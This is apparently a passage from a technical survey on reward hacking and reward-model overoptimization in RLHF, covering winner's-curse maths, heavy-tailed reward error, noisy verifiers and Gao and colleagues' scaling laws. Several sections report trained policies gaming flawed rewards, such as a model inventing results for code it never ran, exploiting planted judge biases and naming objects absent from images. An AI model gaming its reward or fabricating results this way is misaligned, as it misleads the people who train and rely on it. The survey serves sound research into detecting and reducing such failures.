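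Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" and so can't be optimized safely. The theorem implies that they are hackable, but not that optimizing them is unsafe, because it doesn't measure how much true reward the policy loses. In the example with A, B and C, a policy that maximizes the proxy always gives C, which is also the best answer. The definition of hacking includes losses as small as a thousandth of a point, and pairs of policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that later work should ignore small losses and weight policies by how likely training is to reach them.

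*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a weaker requirement for a safe proxy. It considers proxies that correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behavior. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy. By this standard, the example above is safe, and whether a real reward model is safe depends on the errors it makes on the highest-scoring answers.

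### The inflated score of the winner

Suppose all the answers to a prompt are equally good and the reward model makes the mildest kind of error, an independent draw for each answer from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No answer's score is too high on average, but best-of-N picks the answer with the most favorable error.

The size of the inflation is the expected value of the largest of N standard normal draws. For the largest draw to fall at $z$, one of the N draws must land there, with density $\varphi(z)$, and the other $N-1$ must fall below it, each with probability $\Phi(z)$. The average is therefore

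$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz,$$

which is about 1.54 for 10 answers and 2.51 for 100. The winner's score is too high by that much, and its true reward is no better than any other answer's. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse.

A second, independently trained model would remove the inflation in this case, because its errors would be independent of the first model's. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this remedy fails when the errors aren't purely random. If both models are too simple for the data, or if their training pulls uncertain estimates toward a default value, they can overrate the same choices. In a simulation of matching refugees to cities, designed so that no policy could beat random assignment, the standard evaluation method still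 estimated employment gains of around 60%.

Now let the answers differ in quality. Write the score as $r = r^* + e$, with the true reward $r^*$ and the error $e$ independent and normally distributed. Measured from the base policy's averages, the expected true reward of an answer with a given score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r^* \mid r\,] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}\; r.$$

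This is regression to the mean. The slope is the covariance of $r^*$ and $r$ divided by the variance of $r$, and because the error is independent of $r^*$, the covariance equals $\mathrm{Var}(r^*)$. Best-of-N selects using only the score, so its average gain in true reward is the same fraction of its average gain in score. If the true reward and the error have equal variance, that fraction is one half.

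For example, if true quality and reward error both have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring of 100 answers has a score 3.55 points above average, but its true quality is only 1.77 points above average. Selecting by an exact score would give an answer 2.51 points above average in quality. With the noisy score, matching that takes about 3,000 answers.

KL-regularized training is inefficient in the same way. When the error is independent of the true reward, the factor it adds to each answer's probability has no effect on the average true reward. At $\beta = 1$, the average true reward rises by 1 point, as it would with an exact score, but the policy moves 1 nat from the base policy instead of 0.5.

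However hard one optimizes, Gaussian error of this kind never makes the true reward fall. The formula also suggests what a fall would require. If the error is still Gaussian but correlated with the true reward, the fraction becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Cov}(r^*, e)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*) + \mathrm{Var}(e) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r^*, e)}.$$

It is negative only if the reward model tends to give worse answers higher scores in the base policy's ordinary output. Developers would notice this at once, because the reward model would get most test comparisons wrong. So a reward model that does well in testing but fails under optimization must have errors that behave differently at the extremes.

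### Rare and very large errors

Rare errors can make the true reward fall even when the errors are independent of answer quality. Suppose true rewards follow a standard normal distribution and the reward model scores answers exactly, except that one answer in 1,000, chosen at random, gets a 10-point bonus. The table shows the average score and true reward of the highest-scoring answer.

| N | Score of the winner | True reward of the winner | True reward with an exact score |
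|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 3.9 |

A sample of 100 draws usually contains no bonus answer, and the score works almost perfectly. A sample of 1,000 usually contains one, and that answer gets the highest score regardless of its quality. The selected answer's true reward drops from 2.3 to 1.4, while its score more than doubles. The true reward stays above zero, the base policy's average, because bonus answers are no worse than others. A sample of 10,000 contains about ten bonus answers, so quality again begins to affect which one is selected.

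The recovery happens only because every bonus has the same size. If there were always a rarer and larger bonus further out, it would never come. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, make this precise with the idea of a heavy tail. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{z\to\infty} \exp(tz)\,\Pr(e > z) = \infty \quad\text{for every } t > 0,$$

which means that large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential. Power laws have this property. Normal and exponential distributions don't, and are light-tailed. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

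They prove that a KL penalty can't be relied on to stop a policy from exploiting heavy-tailed scores. If the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The construction takes a threshold $t$ and raises the chance of a score above it to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Those scores all exceed $t$, so they contribute at least $c$ to the average. If the base policy exceeds the threshold with probability $q$, the KL divergence is roughly

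$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{q}.$$

As the threshold rises, $q$ shrinks and the logarithm grows. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the whole expression goes to zero.

Suppose the chance of an error above $z$ is $z^{-3}$. Errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers and average 1,500. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains 15 points and diverges from the base policy by about 0.15 nats. Errors above 100,000 are a million times rarer, but a policy that gives them 0.01% of the time also gains 15 points and diverges by only 0.0024 nats. With an exponential tail, the same two steps would each gain about 10 points and add about 10 nats of divergence. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy behaves almost exactly like the base policy nearly all the time, so its average true reward hardly changes if the true reward is light-tailed.

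By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, the true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that answers can be arbitrarily good. They get the same contrast when they model optimization as choosing a random answer from those that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the true reward returns to the base average if the error is independent and heavy-tailed, but can rise indefinitely if the error has a sufficiently light tail.

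These theorems show that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the score and the divergence would keep growing under an ordinary KL penalty. They are more worried about setups that hold the divergence at a fixed target, because a policy can then raise its score by making its hacks more extreme without making them more frequent. Bounding the reward rules out heavy tails, but it could distort tasks whose true rewards are heavy-tailed, such as trading stocks.

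They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters. Starling's scores on 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens also looked normal, but Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous.

Sampling rarely reaches the far tail of the reward distribution, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers. The Llama model would almost never produce this sequence. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the Llama model and raise the average score by about 0.02 points.

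This is decent evidence that those two models lacked the extreme scores the construction needs. However, it concerns the total score, not the error itself, and a stronger search might find more extreme scores. It is also weak evidence about larger reward models or companies' private ones.

### What independence leaves out

The reassuring results all assume that the error is independent of the true reward, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be false in practice. Researchers have measured falls in true reward with reward models much like these, and light-tailed independent error can't explain them. Kwa and colleagues' explanation is that the answers with the largest errors tend to be bad ones. An answer usually has to be strange to have a huge error, and strange answers are seldom good. In the hidden installation failures from the last section, for example, the score is too high precisely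 when the work has gone wrong.

One might hope that a weaker assumption would do, for instance that the error averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. True rewards follow a standard normal distribution. For answers between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and for all others the score is exact. Answers that score above 1 have an average true reward of about 0.74. Answers that score above 4 average only about 0.32, because nearly all of them are mediocre answers with lucky errors. (The paper gives the limit for very high thresholds as 0. It is actually 1, since the luckiest errors needed are smaller for answers near the top of the mediocre range, but the true reward still can't grow without limit.)

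A reward model's scores can therefore be right on average for good, bad and middling answers and still become less reliable as optimization gets stronger. Average error on a test set wouldn't show this.

### Flipping rewards at random

Tasks with checkable answers make it possible to control the shape of the error, because researchers can start from a correct reward and corrupt it. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative rejects a right one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze what happens when both occur at random. They define

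$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate},$$

which is the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers (and has nothing to do with the $J$ for a policy's value). They study group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt. If $p$ is the chance of a wrong answer, it changes at the rate

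$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Above zero, the policy improves and eventually reaches the same accuracy as with clean rewards. At zero it drifts, and below zero it gets worse. The noise changes how long learning takes but not where it ends, as long as right answers still earn more on average.

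Rad and colleagues saw the same boundary when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python. The boundary also fits the experiment from the first section, in which a Qwen model learned well with the rewards on 40% of questions flipped, where $J$ is 0.2. Gupta and Joshi report that the model learned nothing at 50%, where $J$ is zero. The formula doesn't explain why a Llama model collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is 0.4.

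Real training also stops before reaching the eventual outcome that the theory predicts. In the Python experiment, accuracy with clean rewards was 20.8%. At $J = 0.3$ it was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, although the theory treats the two alike. Another group, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, found that random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That group used a KL penalty, which makes noise more harmful. With an exact reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL-regularized solution takes a policy that is right 5% of the time to 99.9%. With 40% of rewards flipped, the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.2, and the same formula gives only 28%. Longer training wouldn't recover the lost accuracy, but a weaker penalty would.

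*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports much milder effects on programming tasks. It varied the false-positive and false-negative rates between 5% and 50% and recorded the best average unit-test score in each run. The score was 0.892 with both rates at 5%, 0.869 at 30%, 0.851 at 40%, and 0.781 at 50%. Each setting had essentially one run, and each score is the best of about 26 evaluations, so the optimizer's curse applies here too. Raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 15% even appears to help slightly. The paper warns against concluding from its results that either kind of error is worse than the other.

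*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes the claim that such training tolerates noise. In earlier work, a Qwen mathematics model lost little accuracy when trained on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked those keys and found about 16% were correct. After they removed the correct ones, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was 9 points lower than with clean keys, and no better than when the reward checked only the format of the answer. They found no harmless level of noise. Averaged over five benchmarks, the loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%.

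To study natural mistakes, they then checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected the 62% that had errors. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7% to 12.1% lower than training on the corrected set.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference between these results to the kind of error in each experiment. A random flip favors no particular wrong answer. The wrong keys in the mathematics experiment came from the model's own mistakes, so they rewarded answers that it already tended to give, and its average reward in training was more than twice as high as with clean keys. This explanation seems right, and it makes the mathematics experiment, which had the more pessimistic result, the better guide to RLHF in one respect. A reward model's errors are also fixed, and if developers built the reward model from the same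 base model as the policy, some of its errors may favor what the policy already tends to write.

### Rewards with no information at all

The strangest results come from random rewards. Shao and colleagues (2025), whose work Gupta and Joshi review, used them to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B and raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Taken at face value, this would mean that reward quality hardly matters.

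There is reason to doubt this result, because a random reward gives the policy no direction on average. Llama and OLMo2 models also improved little or got worse in the same experiment. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same contrast between the Qwen mathematics model and a Llama model. It attributes the contrast to the benchmark having leaked into Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model completed 54.6% of the problems and the Llama model completed 3.8%. On a newer benchmark that had not leaked, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

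*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether leakage fully explains the gains, because it found them in other model families too. It argues that random rewards, combined with the limits that training algorithms place on each update, mainly change how varied the policy's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that chance updates sometimes strengthen useful behavior that the starting model already has. The papers use different prompts, models and training settings, and the question is still open. No proposed explanation involves the policy learning from random rewards which answers are right, so the gains are better evidence about the starting model than about how much reward error training can tolerate.

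### Errors that favor one kind of answer

A low error rate is no longer reassuring when the errors depend on some feature of the answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the source of the "python" example in the first section, trained models on sums of decimal numbers with several faulty checkers. When the checker rewarded any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. It didn't collapse as it did with "python", because in its outputs the model opened with "Certainly" and then did the arithmetic mostly as before. To collect the "python" reward, it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the result.

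The researchers measured this difference by how far the true reward of answers containing a trigger phrase was above or below average. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Phrases that were common at the start led to collapse if they tended to appear in worse answers, and to a plateau if they tended to appear in better ones. Rare phrases that tended to appear in worse answers usually disappeared before the model learned to use them, but rare phrases that tended to appear in better answers could spread along with the correct behavior.

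In the example from the first section, confidence is a feature of this last kind. Once almost every answer sounds confident, confidence no longer separates good answers from bad ones.

Two other results from the same experiments show how little the error rate predicts the outcome. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, and training plateaued. Halving the accepted range, so that it lay only above or only below the right answer, reduced the checker's mistakes at first but led to a worse outcome, apparently because all the remaining errors were in the same direction. Another checker rejected every answer in English, so it was wrong about nearly all the correct answers, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. A policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers a consistent false negative, and doing so may interfere little with the task. If the checker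 consistently accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the policy can learn to produce that instead of doing the task.

Learned judges, which are closer to the reward models in RLHF, show the same pattern. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps, and took longer to exploit the biases less related to the task. In another experiment, a model's score on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% when it was trained against a reward model for reasoning steps.

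A larger policy doesn't fix a reward that is biased in one direction. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. Their simplest reward checked only the form of the output and strongly favored refusals. Training raised the reward of a 2-billion-parameter model, but the quality of its answers, as scored by a much larger judge model, fell by 0.98 on a ten-point scale. The judge classed 42.6% of its outputs as reward hacking. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that share was 18.3%, but the answers were still worse than before training in 54.9% of comparisons.

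Changing the reward helped more. Adding a check for keywords from a reference answer raised average quality slightly at every model size and cut the largest model's hacking rate to 11.9%. Yao and colleagues then added points for mentioning visual evidence, which the reward again checked by keyword. The smallest model's hacking rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7%, and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous questions, as the model learned to mention objects whether or not they were in the picture.

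## Overoptimization measured with a stand-in annotator

To measure how far true reward falls under optimization, researchers need to know the true reward of far more answers than people could judge at a reasonable cost. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaces human annotators with a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT. This model's score, called the gold reward, is the true reward by definition. When the model compares two answers, it always labels the one with the higher score as better.

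The labels have no bias or noise relative to that target. The annotator is therefore ideal, as in the 16-comparison toy problem, but the setting uses real prompts and real language models. Any errors in a reward model fitted to these labels must come from limited data or from the model and its training.

The annotator labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of them for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The proxies are deliberately smaller than the annotator. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* explains that this difference in size imitates the real situation, in which people's preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. Gao and colleagues then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-N with N up to 60,000 or PPO without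 a KL penalty. They shifted all scores so that the base policy averages zero, and scaled the gold reward to a standard deviation of 1.

One of the prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 picks "A sponge", which has a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 picks a sentence about a tornado. The proxy scores it at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold reward is −0.34. The gold reward for this prompt recovers at larger N. Results for single prompts are erratic, and a clear pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

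### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues express the average gold reward $R$ as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. They found that one formula fits best-of-N and another fits reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. (This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty.) Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down.

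Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which puts the peak at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R = \beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

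The table compares two best-of-N curves with invented coefficients. Both have $\alpha = 1$, but the second has half the $\beta$, as a better reward model might.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, $\beta = 0.3$ | Gold reward, $\beta = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 43 | 2.8 | 0.83 (peak) | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.66 | 1.54 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.40 | 1.63 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.16 | 1.66 |

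With $\beta = 0.3$, drawing more than 43 answers wastes computation and lowers the gold reward. At about N = 180,000, the gold reward would return to zero, no better than that of a single random answer. Halving $\beta$ doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs, so the second curve, with $\beta = 0.15$, doesn't peak until about N = 180,000.

A reinforcement learning curve with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.18$ (also invented) peaks at 1.07, after 35 nats. The formula can't be right near the start, where it gives the curve an infinite slope. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and report that alternatives without the flaw fitted or extrapolated worse.

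Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-N formula also held beyond the data they used to choose it. They settled on it when they had data only up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. *RePO* (2025) later fitted their reinforcement learning curve to results from a method that trains directly on comparisons, with GPT-4 win rates in place of gold reward, and reports a good fit.

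### What moves the peak

Larger reward models could be optimized further. As the proxies grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, $\beta$ fell smoothly for both methods, roughly logarithmically with parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ was enough for all sizes. Developers can use these trends to estimate from small reward models how far a larger one could be optimized.

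More data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, below which reward models of every size learned little. After one pass through 2,000 comparisons, the average test loss was 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 expected from giving both answers even odds. Four passes through the same 2,000 lowered it only to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger reward models didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to get past this threshold, though Gao and colleagues mention that some unpublished results at OpenAI contradicted this. They found no simple formula for the effect of data, and Aouad and colleagues later addressed this gap with their square-root-of-log law.

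Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters exploited the flawed reward model about as fast as one with 1.2 billion. The gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between learned and gold reward was nearly the same. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less. They tested only these two sizes.

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods because a policy can also change in ways unrelated to reward. At the same learned reward, the methods looked more alike, and PPO eventually reached a higher gold reward. A reward model that does well under best-of-N can still fail under PPO. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tested several kinds of reward model with a 13-billion-parameter gold model.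 Three gave similar results under best-of-N, but two of those degraded quickly under PPO.

Adding a KL penalty, as is standard practice, gave a higher learned reward at a given KL divergence, but no higher gold reward. The policy moved along the same gold-reward curve and stopped sooner, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds in general, a KL penalty limits overoptimization only by limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point, and developers still have to know where gold reward peaks.

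### What kind of error makes the reward fall

As the last section showed, independent normal error can't make the true reward fall. Missing information in the labels about the size of reward gaps can't explain the fall in gold reward either, because best-of-N uses only the order of the answers.

The remaining explanations are that the errors are independent of quality but occasionally very large, like the 10-point bonuses in the earlier example, or that they are correlated with some feature that optimization selects for. Independent errors of any size can't push average quality below the base policy's, but both fitted curves eventually fall below zero, which is the base policy's score. If the curves hold that far out, the errors must be correlated with the quality of the answers that optimization favors.

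Gao and colleagues discuss their results using the four kinds of Goodhart effect in David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true reward plus noise, so some of the optimization selects for high noise instead of high true reward. Gao and colleagues see this effect in $\alpha$. The learned reward grows roughly in proportion to $d$, and the amount by which its slope exceeds $\alpha$ measures the reward lost to noise.

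Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization takes the policy outside the range in which the proxy was accurate. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the reward model learns to reward length, even at lengths where it no longer helps. Gao and colleagues expect this kind of failure to cause most of the fall, and so most of $\beta$. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

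Length can also illustrate causal Goodhart, in which a feature correlates with quality only because both have a common cause. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Gao and colleagues say this would look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. The fourth kind, adversarial Goodhart, requires a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable ones.

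This reading of the two coefficients is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The gold-reward curves don't show which feature the policy exploited, or whether the reward model would have scored that feature correctly on more ordinary answers.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the extremal case in a toy problem where the possible answers are points in a square and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. At first the reward model ranks the policy's answers accurately. As the policy moves, the reward model becomes less accurate on the new answers, and the true reward rises and then falls. Retraining the reward model to fit the region the policy has reached lets the policy get close to the optimum in three rounds.

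### Fresh labels for the trained policy

Developers of language models do something similar when they collect new comparisons from the trained policy and repeat the whole process. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. They assumed that $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, that the distances add up, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. The total gold reward is then

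$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k.$$

In the reinforcement learning example above, four rounds would raise the gold reward at 35 nats from 1.07 to 2.54.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter annotator, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 410-million-parameter policy. In the first round, the gold score collapsed to negative values beyond a divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence if each round restarted from the base policy. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

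Continuing from the last trained policy, which is closer to what the formula assumes, worked much worse. The policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This suggests that fresh labels are better at preventing overoptimization than at undoing it. It doesn't quite refute the formula, which describes many short rounds, because Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in each round, well past the peak.

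### Accuracy and reward variance

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, reward models with a lower test loss generally held up better under optimization. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy, the share of test pairs a reward model ranks correctly, is not enough to choose among reward models, because it doesn't measure everything that matters for training.

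Accuracy determines whether a higher score means a better answer. To learn at a reasonable speed, a policy also needs scores that differ among the answers it gives. Razin and colleagues measure this spread with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's answers to a prompt. When it is close to zero, training barely changes the policy.

Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, and two reward models both rank them correctly. The first scores them 1 and 0, and the second scores them 0.51 and 0.49. If the policy has one adjustable number per answer, the gradient for an answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. For the better answer, the gradient is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ under the first reward model and $0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$ under the second, which is 50 times smaller. Rescaling the reward models to the same overall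 spread may not remove this difference, because the second's scores could vary mostly among answers that the policy almost never gives.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. They also prove that, for a policy with a separate parameter for each answer, a reward model with perfect accuracy can take arbitrarily long to do this, while one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly can do it quickly because it scores one very good answer far above all the others. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so inaccuracy is not an advantage in itself. In a third theorem, they show that the reward model that works better for one policy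 can work worse for another, because the variance depends on which answers the policy gives.

They tested this on a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. A sixth proxy was an altered copy of the true reward that ranked answers in the same order but with smaller gaps between their scores.

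| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
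| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the altered copy raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

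These correlations come from only six rewards, the five proxies and the altered copy. The altered copy has perfect accuracy but the lowest variance, which helps make the correlations with accuracy negative. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rank the five trained proxies in the same order, so these five can't show which of the two matters. The evidence that variance matters separately comes from the altered copy and the true reward. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest rise in learned reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match.

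Reward variance mainly affects how fast a policy learns, while accuracy affects where it ends up. With longer training, the policies trained on proxies leveled off sooner and sometimes got worse. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward with less KL divergence. Gao and colleagues plot gold reward against divergence, not training time, so a reward model that only slows learning would not look bad in their curves. For best-of-N, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

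Other comparisons also found accuracy to be a weak guide to the quality of the trained policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive relationship between the two, and reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of different quality. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and tried to improve on plain accuracy. Their adjusted measure doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average, since training will then seldom favor that answer. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

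In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that more accurate judges can train worse policies. They trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which write out a verdict instead of a score, to imitate a 32-billion-parameter gold judge of short stories. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered at once. But in 7 of 8 matched settings, the policy trained by the judge that answered at once reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. The average lead was 126 Elo points, or about two wins in every three comparisons on the usual scale. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so this result doesn't show that reasoning itself made the policies worse. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same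 judge with 82.3%.

### What a model annotator leaves out

A stand-in annotator makes exact measurement possible, but only of errors that the proxy doesn't share with the annotator. Gao and colleagues built the annotator and the proxies on the same family of models, and they warn that similarities between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to people. The design also leaves out any difference between the annotator's labels and what people want. In the riddle example, the gold model gives "A sponge" 0.48 and an answer about potholes 0.55, so a policy that moved from the first to the second would count as improving.

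Raychev and colleagues found signs of the same problem. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy that the gold judge ranked higher began with the same line. When a larger judge compared 40 pairs from that setting, it picked the other policy's story in 23 of them. Across two settings, it agreed with the gold judge's ranking in 42 of 80 pairs, which is too close to even to confirm or overturn that ranking. Both judges came from the Qwen family, and no people took part.

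There is also some evidence from human annotators. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on comparisons by paid annotators and had people judge the results. As the learned reward rose, the models' win rate against a reference model first rose and then fell, so the pattern isn't an artifact of using a model as the annotator. The same happened with simulated annotators whose choices varied about as much as people's. The win rate didn't fall with a single, very consistent GPT-4 annotator, and the researchers suggest that variable labels make overoptimization worse.

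Overoptimization can't require variable labels, because Gao and colleagues' annotator was always consistent and the gold reward still fell. The GPT-4 experiment may have stopped too early to show a fall. Its best-of-N runs went up to N = 1,024, or about 5.9 nats, and in the table of invented curves, the better reward model's curve is still rising at that point.

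## Ensembles of reward models and the errors they share

The fall in gold reward suggests that some reward error is correlated with the features that optimization favors, but it doesn't show where that error comes from. Combining several reward models can help identify the source. Averaging should shrink errors that come from random initialization, because they differ from model to model, but errors that come from the comparisons or from a shared base model should remain.

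### What averaging removes

Suppose $k$ reward models have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of the errors have correlation $\rho$. The sum of the errors has a variance made up of $k$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the average error:

$$\frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big).$$

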